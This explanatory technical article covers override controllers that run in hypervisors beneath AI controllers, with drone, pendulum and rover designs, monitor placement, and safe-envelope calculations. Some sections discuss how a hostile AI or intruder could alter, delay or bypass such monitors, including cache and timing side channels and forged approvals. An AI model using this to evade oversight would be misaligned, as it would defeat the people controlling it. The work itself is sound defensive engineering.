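# Override controllers that run in a hypervisor beneath an AI controller

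## What an override controller beneath an AI does

An override controller is a small trusted program that checks an AI system's actions and replaces or stops those that break set limits. In some designs it runs in a hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, and the AI runs above it in one of those machines. The AI is in control nearly all the time, and the override controller steps in when a command breaks a limit or fails to arrive. As long as the hypervisor works as intended, the AI cannot switch the override controller off. Engineers have tried this design on drone computers, a laboratory pendulum and a small rover, and a 2025 proposal would use a hypervisor to contain AI models that may be hostile.

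### The drone example

An AI might control a drone by sending a velocity command every 50 milliseconds. *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of this kind with two computers. One, a Raspberry Pi 3 (a cheap single-board computer), works out where the drone should go and sends a velocity vector, which gives a speed and a direction. The other runs the autopilot, which flies the drone at the last velocity it received. In the demonstration, the program that chose the velocities followed a set route. A neural network could replace that program without other changes, because the design does not depend on how commands are produced, and de Niz and colleagues list untrusted machine learning among the intended uses. The AI control application is whichever program chooses the velocities.

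At the start of each period, the application reads the drone's state, including its position, and computes a velocity command. Suppose the drone is well inside the virtual fence that bounds its flight, and the command is 5 metres per second east. The command first goes to the logical enforcer, which determines that the drone will stay within its limits and passes the command on unchanged. The call that delivers the command to the enforcer also notifies the hypervisor that this period's command has arrived. The command then travels down a serial line to the autopilot, which sets the motors.

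Near the eastern fence, the same command fails the check. The logical enforcer discards it and sends a safe action instead. The simplest safe action is "hover", which for this drone is the null vector, or zero speed in every direction. The AI control application cannot prevent this, but it can send another command 50 milliseconds later.

In the remaining case no command arrives, perhaps because the application has crashed or is stuck in a long computation. This is dangerous because the autopilot keeps the last velocity it received, and a drone at 10 metres per second covers half a metre in every period. So a timer that the AI cannot access runs out before the period ends and triggers the temporal enforcer, a few lines of code in the hypervisor that send "hover". The enforcer doesn't need the drone's position, because the designers set the limits so that hovering is safe anywhere inside them.

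De Niz and colleagues tested the real mission and flight computers and their software with a simulated drone. They caused both temporary and permanent failures and found that the protections worked in both cases.

### Hypervisors, privilege and trust

On an ordinary computer, one operating system controls the hardware. A hypervisor lets several operating systems share the machine by running each in its own virtual machine. A virtual machine works like a separate computer for the software inside it, with some memory, processor time and devices. A virtual machine and its contents are called a guest. The drone's guest holds a full Linux-type operating system, the AI control application and the libraries it needs.

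A type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, while a type 2 hypervisor runs as a program on a conventional operating system, as VirtualBox does on a Windows laptop. A break-in to that operating system therefore also exposes the type 2 hypervisor and everything that relies on it. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), designers who mix critical and uncritical software on one machine favour type 1 because its small code base leaves less to attack and it controls the hardware directly. When the drone's computer powers on, its hypervisor takes control before any guest starts.

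A guest cannot simply overwrite the hypervisor, because the processor prevents it. Processors run each piece of code at one of several privilege levels. Applications have the lowest, the core of the operating system (the kernel) has a higher one, and the hypervisor has a higher one still. Certain instructions and settings work only at the higher levels, and when less privileged code tries to use them, the processor interrupts it and hands control to more privileged code. The hypervisor also keeps tables that determine which parts of physical memory a guest can access, and the guest cannot edit them. A program "beneath" the AI is lower in the software stack but higher in privilege.

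The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a safety claim to hold. For the drone, it consists of the processor, the hypervisor, the logical and temporal enforcers and, strictly, the autopilot and position sensors. The AI and most of the guest's operating system are outside it. Biondi, Nesti and colleagues draw a similar line for machines controlled by neural networks in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*. The software they trust consists of the hypervisor and one "critical domain", a virtual machine with a simple backup controller and a real-time operating system. They require the machine to stay safe as long as those two are intact, even if the AI's side crashes or an attacker compromises it.

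Engineers often want the trusted part to be deterministic, which can mean either that the same input always gives the same output or that the program always finishes within a known time. A neural network with fixed weights may well give the same answer, right or wrong, to the same camera image every time, yet take very different amounts of time to do so. Nesti and colleagues trace this variation to the software frameworks and graphics processors that run such networks, whose makers optimise for the average case rather than the worst. For the drone, timing matters as much as consistent output, since a correct command that arrives in the next period is meant for a place the drone has left. The code that sends "hover" is deterministic in both senses because it has almost no input and very little to compute.

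### Three functions and three threats

The most visible function of an override controller is enforcing an operational envelope, the set of states and actions the AI is allowed. The drone's envelope is defined by the fence and the space around other aircraft. The controller checks the command and the drone's state, and does not need the AI's reasons for the command.

The override controller must also restrict the AI's access to processor time and devices. An AI control application could keep the check from running by taking all the processor time, even if it never sent a bad command, so de Niz and colleagues give each task in the guest a time budget and suspend the task when its budget runs out. In the architecture of Biondi and colleagues, the guest with the neural networks has no connection to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. Only the critical domain has one, so the AI's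 commands must go through the monitor to reach the motors.

The remaining function is to intervene without the AI's cooperation. Many software safety features depend on the cooperation of the program they are meant to restrain, as when a program checks its own output or shuts down on request. The drone's hypervisor, by contrast, has its own hardware timer, separate from the guest's, which goes off whatever code the guest is running. CLARE, the hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues use, can shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore it from a trusted backup.

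How good all this has to be depends on what is in the guest, and there are three threats of rising difficulty.

The mildest case is an AI that makes mistakes. Neural networks go wrong on inputs unlike those in their training, and small changes to an image can fool them. Biondi and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that someone has altered so that a car's network fails to recognise it. Such errors may be frequent and serious, but they are not attacks on the monitor, so a correct check and a timer that fires on time provide most of the protection needed.

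A guest under an attacker's control is worse. The software around a neural network is large, uses many outside libraries and may be connected to the internet, so an attacker has many ways in. An intruder who takes over the guest's kernel can run any code there, including code to disable the check, forge its approval or stop the clock. The intruder can therefore defeat any safeguard that relies on that kernel for protection.

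The hardest case is an AI that itself works against the monitor. Such a system is present from the start, chooses every command the monitor sees, and might use permitted actions to learn where the limits lie. Restoring a clean backup would remove an intruder, but it doesn't help here because the backup has the same trained weights. The Guillotine proposal, whose abstract Schneier reproduced in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), addresses this case. It calls for a hypervisor that closes side channels (unintended routes for information, such as timing or shared cache), supported by physical measures that include switches to disconnect the network cables and, at the extreme, flooding the data centre.

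The three threats require different evidence, and authors do not always distinguish them. The drone tests simulated failures of the guest, including a complete failure. De Niz and colleagues also claim protection against malicious attackers, but their experiments included no attacker, so this claim rests on verification of the hypervisor and reasoning about the design.

### Where the design comes from

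Isolation, the older half of the design, comes from computer security. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed a separation kernel, whose only task is to make one shared machine indistinguishable, for each component on it, from a set of separate machines connected by known wires. If it succeeds, the shared machine keeps the security of the separate ones, and engineers can verify the kernel without reference to what the components do. Rushby noted that the kernel closely resembled the virtual machine monitors of the time, now called hypervisors. Unlike them, it had to provide channels between the components but did not have to imitate the underlying hardware exactly. A working example at a British defence laboratory used about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer.

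The same paper describes something very like an override controller. Rushby considered an encryption device between a computer and a network. The software on the computer's side was too large and complex to verify, and it needed an unencrypted line around the encryption unit for packet headers. He put a "censor" on that line, a program that checks whether the traffic has the form of legitimate protocol messages. He argued that a fairly simple censor would not stop every leak but would reduce the capacity for illicit traffic to an acceptable level.

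The 1981 example did not guarantee when a component would run, because each component kept the processor until it gave it up voluntarily. Rushby treated denial of service as a reliability problem rather than a security problem. That was reasonable for a system dedicated to a single function, but not for a drone, which must receive its commands on time.

Timing and a simple fallback controller are ideas from control engineering. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes Simplex, an architecture that switches between a high-assurance control subsystem and a high-performance one. Nesti and colleagues write that Simplex was first used to test new and complex controllers safely on critical systems.

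*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast, complicated one. They put the two in separate virtual machines. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified object, which lets it move items but not add, delete or alter them. When the fast program finishes, the object checks that the list is in order, and a timer limits the wait. If the answer is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does. The example has all three functions: a narrow interface, a check and a timer.

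In control, unlike in sorting, often nobody can tell whether a given command is correct. Simplex therefore applies a weaker test, which is whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after carrying out the command. It rejects commands that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, giving them what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt".

His examples show that the pattern predates neural networks and can be used without them. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that follows the control laws of the older 747. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise. In another example, a hospital patient presses a button for more morphine. The patient is also an unverifiable component, so the infusion pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

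The hypervisor versions date from 2019 on. Earlier systems kept trusted and untrusted software entirely separate, which protected the trusted software but prevented any untrusted program from doing a safety-critical job. In response, De Niz and colleagues split a single task between a guest and the hypervisor. Biondi and colleagues published a plan for a neural-network version, with a list of open problems, and Nesti and colleagues later built one and tested it on an inverted pendulum and a rover. Guillotine extends the approach to AI models that may be hostile.

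"Override controller" is a descriptive name, and searching for it turns up little. Researchers write instead about Simplex, runtime assurance, safety cages and mixed-trust computing, which differ more in emphasis than in principle. Biondi and colleagues give "safety executive" as another name for Simplex, and Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, use "safety monitor" and "guard".

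### The argument for the design

The case for putting an override controller beneath an AI rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can verify the AI to the standard that the application demands.
2. A small monitor can be verified to that standard.
3. What has been proved about the monitor stays true only if the AI cannot alter it.
4. A more privileged layer can prevent that alteration.

If all four hold, the machine stays within its envelope however badly the AI behaves, and the safety case no longer depends on the AI.

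Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the fullest defence of the first premise. Critical industries typically require less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish that, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They lack that understanding of a trained network, because its inner workings come out of experiment on examples. By a standard rule of statistics, a tester needs about three billion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate below one in a billion. If each of the drone's commands counts as a trial, at 20 a second, that would take nearly five years of continuous flight, and testing would have to start again if the network were retrained. The premise may not stay true, however. Bloomfield and Rushby call verification infeasible at present,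 and they describe proposals for AI with built-in guarantees as speculative rather than impossible.

The second premise is the one most likely to fail in practice. It looks easy to satisfy for sorting, since checking that a list is sorted takes much less work than sorting it. The drone's fence is nearly as easy to check, requiring a position, a velocity and some geometry. Avoiding other aircraft is harder to check because the monitor must know where they are. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that in many systems a guard is hard to build without AI to perceive the surroundings, such as the other vehicles around a self-driving car, and then part of the monitor has the same defect it was meant to cover. Biondi and colleagues regard the monitor as probably the hardest part of their architecture, partly because known methods can be so cautious that the neural network is rarely in control.

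The third is almost obvious, but easy to forget. De Niz and colleagues include it in their definition of trust, which requires both verification and protection. A proof applies only to the program as written, so it may not cover the program that actually runs if a fault in the guest can overwrite a comparison in the check or change one of the fence's coordinates in memory.

An experiment supports the fourth, at least against crashes. De Niz and colleagues ran two periodic tasks on the Raspberry Pi, then deliberately triggered a kernel panic in the guest. Nothing in the guest ran again, but the backup code in the hypervisor kept running for both tasks, every second for one and every two seconds for the other. Earlier work had also formally verified that the hypervisor keeps its guest's memory isolated, which is relevant to attacks as well as crashes. An AI that probes the hardware for side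 channels is a harder test, because a guest can learn things through timing or a shared cache without writing to any memory it does not own. For this reason, Guillotine proposes extending the isolation into the processor, and still calls for a way to cut the cable.

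## Choosing where the override controller runs

An AI, or an intruder who has taken over its software, can defeat an override controller by altering its code or data, delaying its answer until it is too late to matter, or bypassing it by sending commands to the motors through another route. Where the controller runs determines what has to fail before each of these is possible, and how much the protection costs.

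*Virtualizing Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Cinque, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2021) surveys industrial practice and distinguishes several kinds of isolation between virtual machines. Spatial isolation keeps one machine from changing another's code, data or devices. Temporal isolation limits how much one machine can slow another by using up shared resources. Whether the AI can bypass the override controller depends mostly on which machine controls the connection to the motors. If the AI's machine can write to that connection directly, it can command the motors however well protected the override controller is.

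### Six places to put the monitor

The simplest place to run the override controller is inside the AI's own program, as a function that every command passes through before it is sent. This needs no extra hardware and adds only a function call. But the function shares memory with the neural network's libraries, so one stray write can alter it, and a crash or an endless loop in the program can stop it. It can therefore be relied on to catch wrong outputs only when the program is otherwise working.

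The guest's kernel offers more protection, because the processor stops applications from writing to kernel memory and the kernel can interrupt a program that runs too long. The AI would have to exploit a flaw in the kernel to tamper with the check. But such flaws are likely because, as de Niz and colleagues point out, full operating systems are too complex to verify in practice. The check also stops if the kernel stops. Containers, which give each application its own view of one shared operating system, have the same weakness because they all depend on a single kernel.

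A monitor in a second virtual machine doesn't depend on the guest's kernel. It has its own operating system, which can be small, and to interfere with it the AI would have to break the hypervisor's isolation or exploit a flaw in how the monitor reads the AI's messages. This arrangement adds some latency. In *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Martins and Pinto (2023) measured how long a signal takes to get from one virtual machine to another on a four-core Arm chip. It took 1.5 microseconds with Jailhouse, 1.9 with Bao, 4.6 with Xen and about 18 with seL4, all of them open-source hypervisors. Even the slowest takes up less than 0.04% of the drone's 50-millisecond period. The monitor also has to be running before the AI starts, and Martins and Pinto list the lack of any way to start a critical virtual machine before the others as an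 open problem.

If the two machines share a processor core, the monitor's safety depends on the hypervisor's scheduler, which decides when each of them runs. Giving the monitor its own core removes that dependence. Under static partitioning, the hypervisor fixes at start-up which cores, memory and devices each machine owns, so it needs no scheduler and the AI cannot take the monitor's processor time. According to Cinque and colleagues, static hypervisors are also usually smaller, which makes them easier to test and certify, and they are less prone to failures from misconfiguration. However, the AI cannot use the monitor's core even when the monitor is idle.

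Separate cores still share a cache and the path to memory. Martins and Pinto ran benchmarks in one virtual machine while another, on different cores, did nothing but write to memory. Some benchmarks took about twice as long, and dividing the cache between the machines reduced the slowdown but did not eliminate it. The time for a hardware signal to reach a virtual machine rose from 0.84 to 7.3 microseconds with Bao and from 9.4 to 86 microseconds with seL4. Those delays are small for a drone, but Martins and Pinto warn that their memory-writing program was not necessarily the worst case, and an AI that deliberately tried to slow the monitor might cause longer delays.

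The monitor can run inside the hypervisor, where it needs no operating system of its own. The AI would have to defeat the hypervisor, as it would if the monitor ran in a second virtual machine, but any mistake in the monitor is now a mistake in the hypervisor. Some processors offer another privileged place to run the monitor, such as the secure mode that Arm calls TrustZone. Martins and Pinto left TrustZone-based hypervisors out of their tests because these hypervisors scale poorly to several cores and few people maintain them.

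A monitor on a separate board shares no cache, memory or hypervisor with the AI. The AI can reach it only through the cable between them or anything else connected to both. Rushby designed the separation kernel to imitate this physical arrangement on one machine. Nesti and colleagues describe separate platforms as a typical way to combine neural networks with safety-critical software, but say they are unsuitable where size, weight and power are tightly limited.

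| Where the monitor runs | What must fail before the AI can alter it | What must fail before the AI can delay it | What must fail before the AI can bypass it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own process | Only the AI's program | Only the AI's program | Nothing, if the program can open the motors' device | A function call; no proof without verifying the AI's program |
| The guest's kernel | The kernel | The kernel | The kernel | A system call; a kernel too complex to verify |
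| A second virtual machine on a shared core | The hypervisor, or the monitor's handling of messages | The hypervisor's scheduler, or its control of cache and memory traffic | The hypervisor, or the assignment of devices | Roughly 1.5 to 18 microseconds per signal; a second operating system to verify |
| A second virtual machine on its own cores | The hypervisor, or the monitor's handling of messages | The hypervisor's control of cache and memory traffic | The hypervisor, or the assignment of devices | The same latency and verification, plus at least one core |
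| The hypervisor | The hypervisor | The hypervisor's timer or scheduler | The hypervisor, or the assignment of devices | A call into the hypervisor; more code to verify at the highest privilege |
| A separate board | The monitor's handling of messages | The cable, or the monitor's handling of messages | The wiring | More size, weight and power; a second computer to verify, but no hypervisor |

Wherever the monitor runs, the AI can hold up the check on a command by not sending the command.

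### Disjoint and mixed trust

Isolating an AI from other programs is not enough to let it fly a drone. De Niz and colleagues use the term "disjoint-trust computing" for systems in which a small verified hypervisor or kernel runs trusted and untrusted programs on one computer and keeps them completely separate. A car might run a verified brake controller beside an unverified music player, which could crash without affecting the brakes.

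The same separation prevents an unverifiable machine-learning system from driving the car, so a verified program would have to drive instead. De Niz and colleagues object that verifying such a program would be very difficult or practically impossible because autonomous driving is now so complex.

Under mixed trust, an untrusted program may do a critical job as long as a verified component checks its output, as on the drone. This puts the boundary between trusted and untrusted code inside a single task. Data must cross the boundary in every period, and each crossing gives a faulty or hostile program a chance to do harm. Research groups in Pisa and at Carnegie Mellon University have built such systems, with the boundary in different places.

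### Pisa: the monitor in its own virtual machine

The Pisa design, which Biondi and colleagues proposed in 2019 and Nesti and colleagues later built, divides one chip between two virtual machines. The "rich" domain runs Linux and the neural network. The "safe" domain reads the sensors, runs the monitor and the backup controller, and drives the actuators. The CLARE hypervisor isolates the two domains and provides the channels between them.

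In the version that balances an inverted pendulum, the safe domain reads the angles of the arm and the pendulum, calculates their speeds, and writes the result to a port, a slot in memory that holds only the latest message. A Linux program in the rich domain reads the port, runs the neural network, and writes a motor command to another port. The safe domain checks that this message is fresh and that the backup controller could still rescue the pendulum. If both are true, it sends the network's command to the motor. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command. The AI has no access to the motor or the sensors.

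The rich domain has three of the chip's four main cores and 2 gigabytes of memory, while the safe domain has one core, 256 megabytes and a small real-time operating system. The isolation adds little delay, since the safe domain took less than 4 microseconds to read or write a port in 10,000 samples. The full cycle, including Linux and the neural network, took up to 3,976 of the 4,000 microseconds available, so nearly all the delay came from the AI's side.

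Deciding which sensors to put in the safe domain was harder. In the 2019 plan, only the rich domain had access to complex sensors such as high-resolution cameras, because their drivers usually exist only for systems like Linux. Both domains could use simpler sensors. That arrangement limits the data available to the monitor. For a rover, Nesti and colleagues wanted the monitor to measure distances to obstacles itself, so they connected the laser range finder to the safe domain. They also ran Linux there so that they could use ready-made drivers and robotics software.

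That domain ran a stripped-down version of Ubuntu with no internet access and took two of the four cores. It also ran ROS2, a widely used set of robotics software that Nesti and colleagues found sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because of its intricate code. All of this belongs to the trusted computing base. Biondi and colleagues had assumed that the hypervisor and the safe domain would both be certified, and had described systems like Linux as far from certification. The rover therefore shows how the parts work together. It lacks the small, verifiable monitor that the argument for the design requires, though the pendulum comes much closer to having one.

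Both versions depend on CLARE's isolation, for which the 2026 article offers limited evidence. The article does not cover the details of the hypervisor's security mechanisms, and three of its seven authors disclose ties to Accelerat, the company behind CLARE, including board seats, employment and shares. A designer who needs to defend against attackers would want an independent evaluation of the hypervisor.

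### Carnegie Mellon: the monitor in two parts

The drone's design needs neither a second operating system nor a second core. De Niz and colleagues ran it on a Raspberry Pi with only one core active. In *Mixed-trust Computing*, a later journal article on the same approach, de Niz, Andersson and colleagues (2025) split the monitor into three protection domains according to the protection each part needs.

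The AI control application runs in the "untrusted spatio-temporal protection domain", which is an ordinary process in the guest. The guest's kernel protects the application's memory and limits each task's processor time. Nobody has verified that kernel, so the safety claim does not depend on it.

The logical enforcer runs in the "trusted spatial protection domain". It is in the guest's address space, alongside the AI, but the hypervisor protects its memory using tables that apply on top of the guest kernel's own. An intruder who takes over the kernel can rewrite the kernel's tables but cannot change the enforcer.

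The temporal enforcer is in the hypervisor, in the "trusted spatio-temporal protection domain". The hypervisor protects the enforcer's memory and guarantees that the enforcer runs on time.

The logical enforcer cannot have the same guarantee because its input is the AI's command, and the AI decides when to send it. Moving the enforcer into the hypervisor would not solve this, since it would still have to wait for that command. The temporal enforcer avoids the problem because the absence of an approved command is enough to trigger it.

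Messages between the two enforcers must also be protected from forgery. An intruder who forged the notification that a command has arrived could keep the temporal enforcer from acting, even though no command had been approved. The hypervisor therefore checks where in the guest each notification came from and accepts only those from the other enforcer's protected code.

With these protections, any failure in the guest should result in no commands being sent, even if an intruder blocks the enforcer, and the drone then hovers. De Niz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a small piece of code in the guest's kernel that discards late commands. The hypervisor protects the code's memory, so the code can fail only by sending nothing.

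This simplification works only if one fixed action is safe everywhere inside the limits. Hovering is such an action for the drone, but an inverted pendulum has none. It falls if the motor does nothing or pushes with constant force, so its fallback has to read the sensors and respond continuously. That requires a working controller with its own sensor access and guaranteed processor time, as in Pisa's safe domain.

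The logical enforcer also depends on accurate sensor readings, because it needs the drone's true position to judge a command. An intruder who could falsify the position could get a dangerous command approved without changing the enforcer's code, so the readings need as much protection as the code. The Pisa design provides this protection by having the safe domain read the sensors directly.

### What belongs in the hypervisor

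Each function added to the hypervisor gains protection, but it also adds to the code that somebody has to verify. A mistake there can also do more damage. A stray write in the hypervisor could disable the memory protection that keeps the AI contained, whereas the same error by a monitor in its own virtual machine can damage only that machine.

Besides the code for "hover", the Carnegie Mellon hypervisor needs a timer, a scheduler for the trusted parts of all the tasks, and a driver for the serial line so that it can reach the autopilot when the guest has failed. Engineers can add such functions to the hypervisor framework as modules that they protect and verify separately. The designers kept the scheduler simple by letting each trusted part run to the end without interruption. According to the project's web page, *mixed trust*, they did this because tools for verifying interleaved code were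 not mature.

Work in the hypervisor also takes time from the guest. De Niz and colleagues generated random sets of tasks and calculated what proportion of the sets could meet all their deadlines. That proportion fell quickly as the trusted part of each task grew, because each guest task may have to wait for the trusted parts of all the others. A monitor that does its main calculations in the hypervisor could therefore make the AI late more often, which would lead to more interventions.

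seL4, at the other extreme, is a formally verified kernel that does very little itself. When it serves as a hypervisor, a separate program outside the kernel manages each virtual machine. This keeps the most privileged code small but adds delay. Martins and Pinto found that delivering one hardware signal to a guest required four entries into the seL4 kernel, compared with one for each of the other three hypervisors. That largely explains why the signal took 9.4 microseconds with seL4 and 0.84 with Bao.

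Bao and Jailhouse can let hardware signals go straight to the guest, which reduced the delay to about 0.21 microseconds, almost the same as without a hypervisor. But the hypervisor then no longer receives those signals. The drone's hypervisor uses a timer signal to regain control from a guest that has hung, so a designer who wanted this faster method would need another way to interrupt the guest.

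The Pisa design keeps the monitor out of the hypervisor, but this does not necessarily reduce the trusted code. That code also includes the safe domain's operating system and drivers, because a fault there can send a wrong command to the motors. On the rover, these include a version of Linux. A few hundred lines of monitor code added to the hypervisor might well be easier to verify than the same lines plus a second operating system.

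Designers can decide where to put each function by asking what happens if it stops or someone alters it. The temporal enforcer must act when everything else has stopped, so it belongs in the hypervisor or on separate hardware. The logical enforcer needs protected memory because an altered one could approve anything, but it doesn't need a guarantee of running on time because the drone hovers if it stops. Some safety functions need neither. Biondi and colleagues propose a simulator that predicts the effects of the AI's commands and switches to the backup controller early if it predicts trouble. They place it in the rich domain because it contains a copy of the AI's controller. If it fails, the system loses an early warning or falls back needlessly, but the monitor in the safe domain still works.

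### Matching the placement to the threat

A designer can choose a placement in the following order.

1. **Trace every route to the actuators.** The monitor, or the hypervisor on its behalf, must control all of them. If the AI's side keeps a route of its own, moving the monitor will not help.

2. **Decide what the fallback needs.** If one fixed action is safe everywhere inside the limits, a timer and a few lines of code in the hypervisor can provide it. If the fallback has to respond to sensors, it usually needs its own virtual machine and core, or its own board.

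3. **If the AI only makes mistakes, plan for crashes.** The check can run in the guest's kernel, since an honest error in the AI is unlikely to rewrite kernel memory. The timer and the fallback must be outside the guest, because an honest error can still crash it or use up its time. Putting the check in memory that the hypervisor protects is a sensible addition if the hypervisor is there anyway.

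4. **If an attacker may take over the guest, assume that its kernel is lost.** The check then needs hypervisor-protected memory, a second virtual machine or a place in the hypervisor, and its approvals and sensor readings need protection from forgery. The Carnegie Mellon arrangement suits a short check with a fixed fallback, while the Pisa arrangement suits a larger monitor or an active backup controller. In both cases the safety claim is only as good as the evidence for the hypervisor's isolation, so a verified hypervisor is worth some loss of speed.

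5. **If the AI itself may work against the monitor, reduce what they share.** A core of its own protects the monitor's processor time but leaves the cache and memory path in common. Guillotine proposes separate cores for the hypervisor as part of a wider redesign of the hardware. On ordinary hardware, a separate board removes the most sharing, and its size and power matter less in a data centre than on a drone. The board still has to read the AI's messages, so the program that receives them should be small and accept only a simple, fixed format.

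6. **If the necessary placement is too expensive, go back to disjoint trust.** The AI can then advise or do uncritical work, but a verified program or a person has to do the critical job.

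## Defining the limits the AI must stay within

Wherever an override controller runs, it needs a rule that separates permitted commands from forbidden ones. For the drone, the limit must lie far enough inside its fence that the fallback action can still stop it in time. A drone that is one metre from the fence, flying towards it at 5 metres per second and able to lose only 4 metres per second of speed each second, needs more than 3 metres to stop. It will cross the fence whatever the override controller does. If the override controller permitted every command while the drone was inside the fence, it would therefore intervene too late.

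### Safe states and enforceable states

De Niz and colleagues define the limit in terms of states and actions. A state is everything about the machine that matters for safety, such as the drone's position and velocity. An action is a command that the machine carries out for one period. R(α, s) is the set of states the machine might be in one period after it takes action α in state s. The set may contain many states, because wind or an imprecise motor can change a command's result.

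The designers first choose the set of safe states, φ. For the drone, φ contains every state with a position inside the fence, including the state of the drone that is about to cross it. The enforceable states, C_φ, are the largest set that meets two conditions:

1. Every state in C_φ is also in φ.
2. For every state s in C_φ, there is at least one action α for which all of R(α, s) lies in C_φ.

The second condition excludes the drone that is moving too fast to stop before the fence. Full braking keeps it inside for one more period, but leaves it closer to the fence and moving nearly as fast. A few periods later, every available action takes it across. A state is enforceable only if some action leads to states that are also enforceable, and so on indefinitely.

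If a machine has a finite number of states, a program can find C_φ by elimination. It starts with φ and deletes every state in which no action is certain to keep the machine inside the set. Each round of deletions may leave other states without such an action, so the program repeats the process until a round deletes nothing. If no states are left, no controller can guarantee that the machine stays safe.

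Any smaller set that meets the two conditions is also safe to use, though it restricts the AI more. This helps because designers can rarely calculate the largest set exactly.

SafeAct(s) is the set of actions α for which all of R(α, s) lies in C_φ. The logical enforcer passes the AI's command if it belongs to SafeAct(s) and otherwise substitutes an action that does. It may instead use a stricter test that accepts only some actions in SafeAct(s), which can make the check simpler.

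The machine starts in C_φ, and every action that reaches the motors keeps it there for another period, so it is guaranteed never to leave φ. This guarantee holds only if R includes everything that can really happen and the machine receives exactly one approved action in each period.

De Niz and colleagues do not specify which safe action the enforcer should substitute. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts two approaches. A Simplex system switches to a backup controller, while an "active set invariance filter" gradually adjusts the AI's command to satisfy the safety constraints. Near the fence, a Simplex system might make the drone hover, while the filter might let it continue more slowly. The filter interferes less with the AI's task, but it usually has to solve a small optimisation problem in every period, and somebody has to verify that code.

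The temporal enforcer needs a stronger condition. It acts without checking the state, so its one fixed action must belong to SafeAct(s) for every s in C_φ. If C_φ is the largest enforceable set, there may be no such action. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a narrow tree 10 metres away, and can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared in any direction. It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so "hover" would lead to a crash. But it can miss the tree by moving a metre sideways, which takes about 0.7 seconds, while it travels 7 metres forward. The state is therefore enforceable even though hovering there is unsafe. Designers who want "hover" as the fixed action must use a smaller set in which it is always safe, so the limits depend partly on the choice of fallback.

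### How far inside the fence

A short calculation shows where the drone's limit should lie. The speeds and braking rate here are illustrative. Suppose the drone flies straight at the fence at speed v, the fallback takes effect after a delay t, and the drone then brakes at a constant rate a. The distance it needs is

vt + v²/2a.

The fallback can come almost two 50-millisecond periods after the last good command, so the calculation allows a delay of 0.1 seconds. At 5 metres per second, the drone covers 0.5 metres during that delay and another 3.125 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. The limit at that speed must therefore be about 3.6 metres inside the fence.

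| Delay before braking | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.25 m | 3.125 m | 3.375 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.5 m | 3.125 m | 3.625 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 m | 3.125 m | 5.625 m |
| 1 s | 5 m | 3.125 m | 8.125 m |

A delay of 0.1 seconds accounts for about a seventh of the total stopping distance, so a faster override controller would gain little. At one second, the delay accounts for more than 60%. Speed matters more than one would expect from either figure, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 metres per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the drone needs 13.5 metres to stop.

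The limit therefore combines position and speed, so no single line inside the fence can represent it. One metre from the fence, the drone may fly towards it at up to about 2.5 metres per second. It may fly parallel to the fence much faster, since only the speed towards the fence counts.

The calculation also assumes that the drone keeps a steady speed during the delay. If the AI's last command was to speed up, the drone might reach 5.4 metres per second before it began to brake, and it would need nearly 4.2 metres. SafeAct therefore tests where a command could lead as well as the present state. Other uncertainties push the limit further in. If a tailwind reduced the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, the original 3.6 metres would become about 4.7, and a possible one-metre error in the measured position would add another metre.

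### Ways to obtain an envelope

Stopping distance is enough to enforce a fence, but many machines need a more general method. Nesti and colleagues describe three such methods and use two.

The **region of attraction** of a fallback controller is the set of states from which it will return the machine to a chosen resting state, such as a pendulum standing upright. Engineers can find part of this region with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. If this quantity always falls under the fallback controller when it starts below some level, it cannot rise back above that level, just as a ball rolling in a bowl with friction cannot climb out. The states below that level form an envelope, and checking whether the machine is inside it means calculating one number and comparing it with a threshold.

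The method requires equations for the machine and the fallback controller, and both must be fairly simple. It usually produces an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that fits inside the true region but may leave out much of it. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) describes such ellipsoids as usually very conservative and unnecessarily restrictive for the high-performance controller. A neural network can estimate the region instead, but Nesti and colleagues advise certifying it before use, and the monitor was meant to avoid the need to certify a neural network. Designers must also check that the ellipsoid lies inside φ, since a machine might hit something on its way back to rest.

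**Reachability analysis.** A reachability program calculates which states the machine could reach from its present state and whether any of them are unsafe. Engineers can also work backwards from the unsafe states, which resembles the elimination procedure for C_φ. According to Zhong and colleagues, several groups have used reachability to enlarge the region in which the AI may operate. In the enlarged region, however, the backup controller may only be able to keep the machine safe, whereas in the original Simplex design it could also finish the same task with lower performance.

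The main obstacle is computation. A grid with 100 cells per variable has 100 cells for a machine with one variable, 100 million for the four-variable pendulum, and a trillion for a drone with three position and three velocity variables. Nesti and colleagues warn that the method may need more memory and processing than a real-time system can provide. Designers can do some of the computation in advance, but the system still has to store the result and look it up in time.

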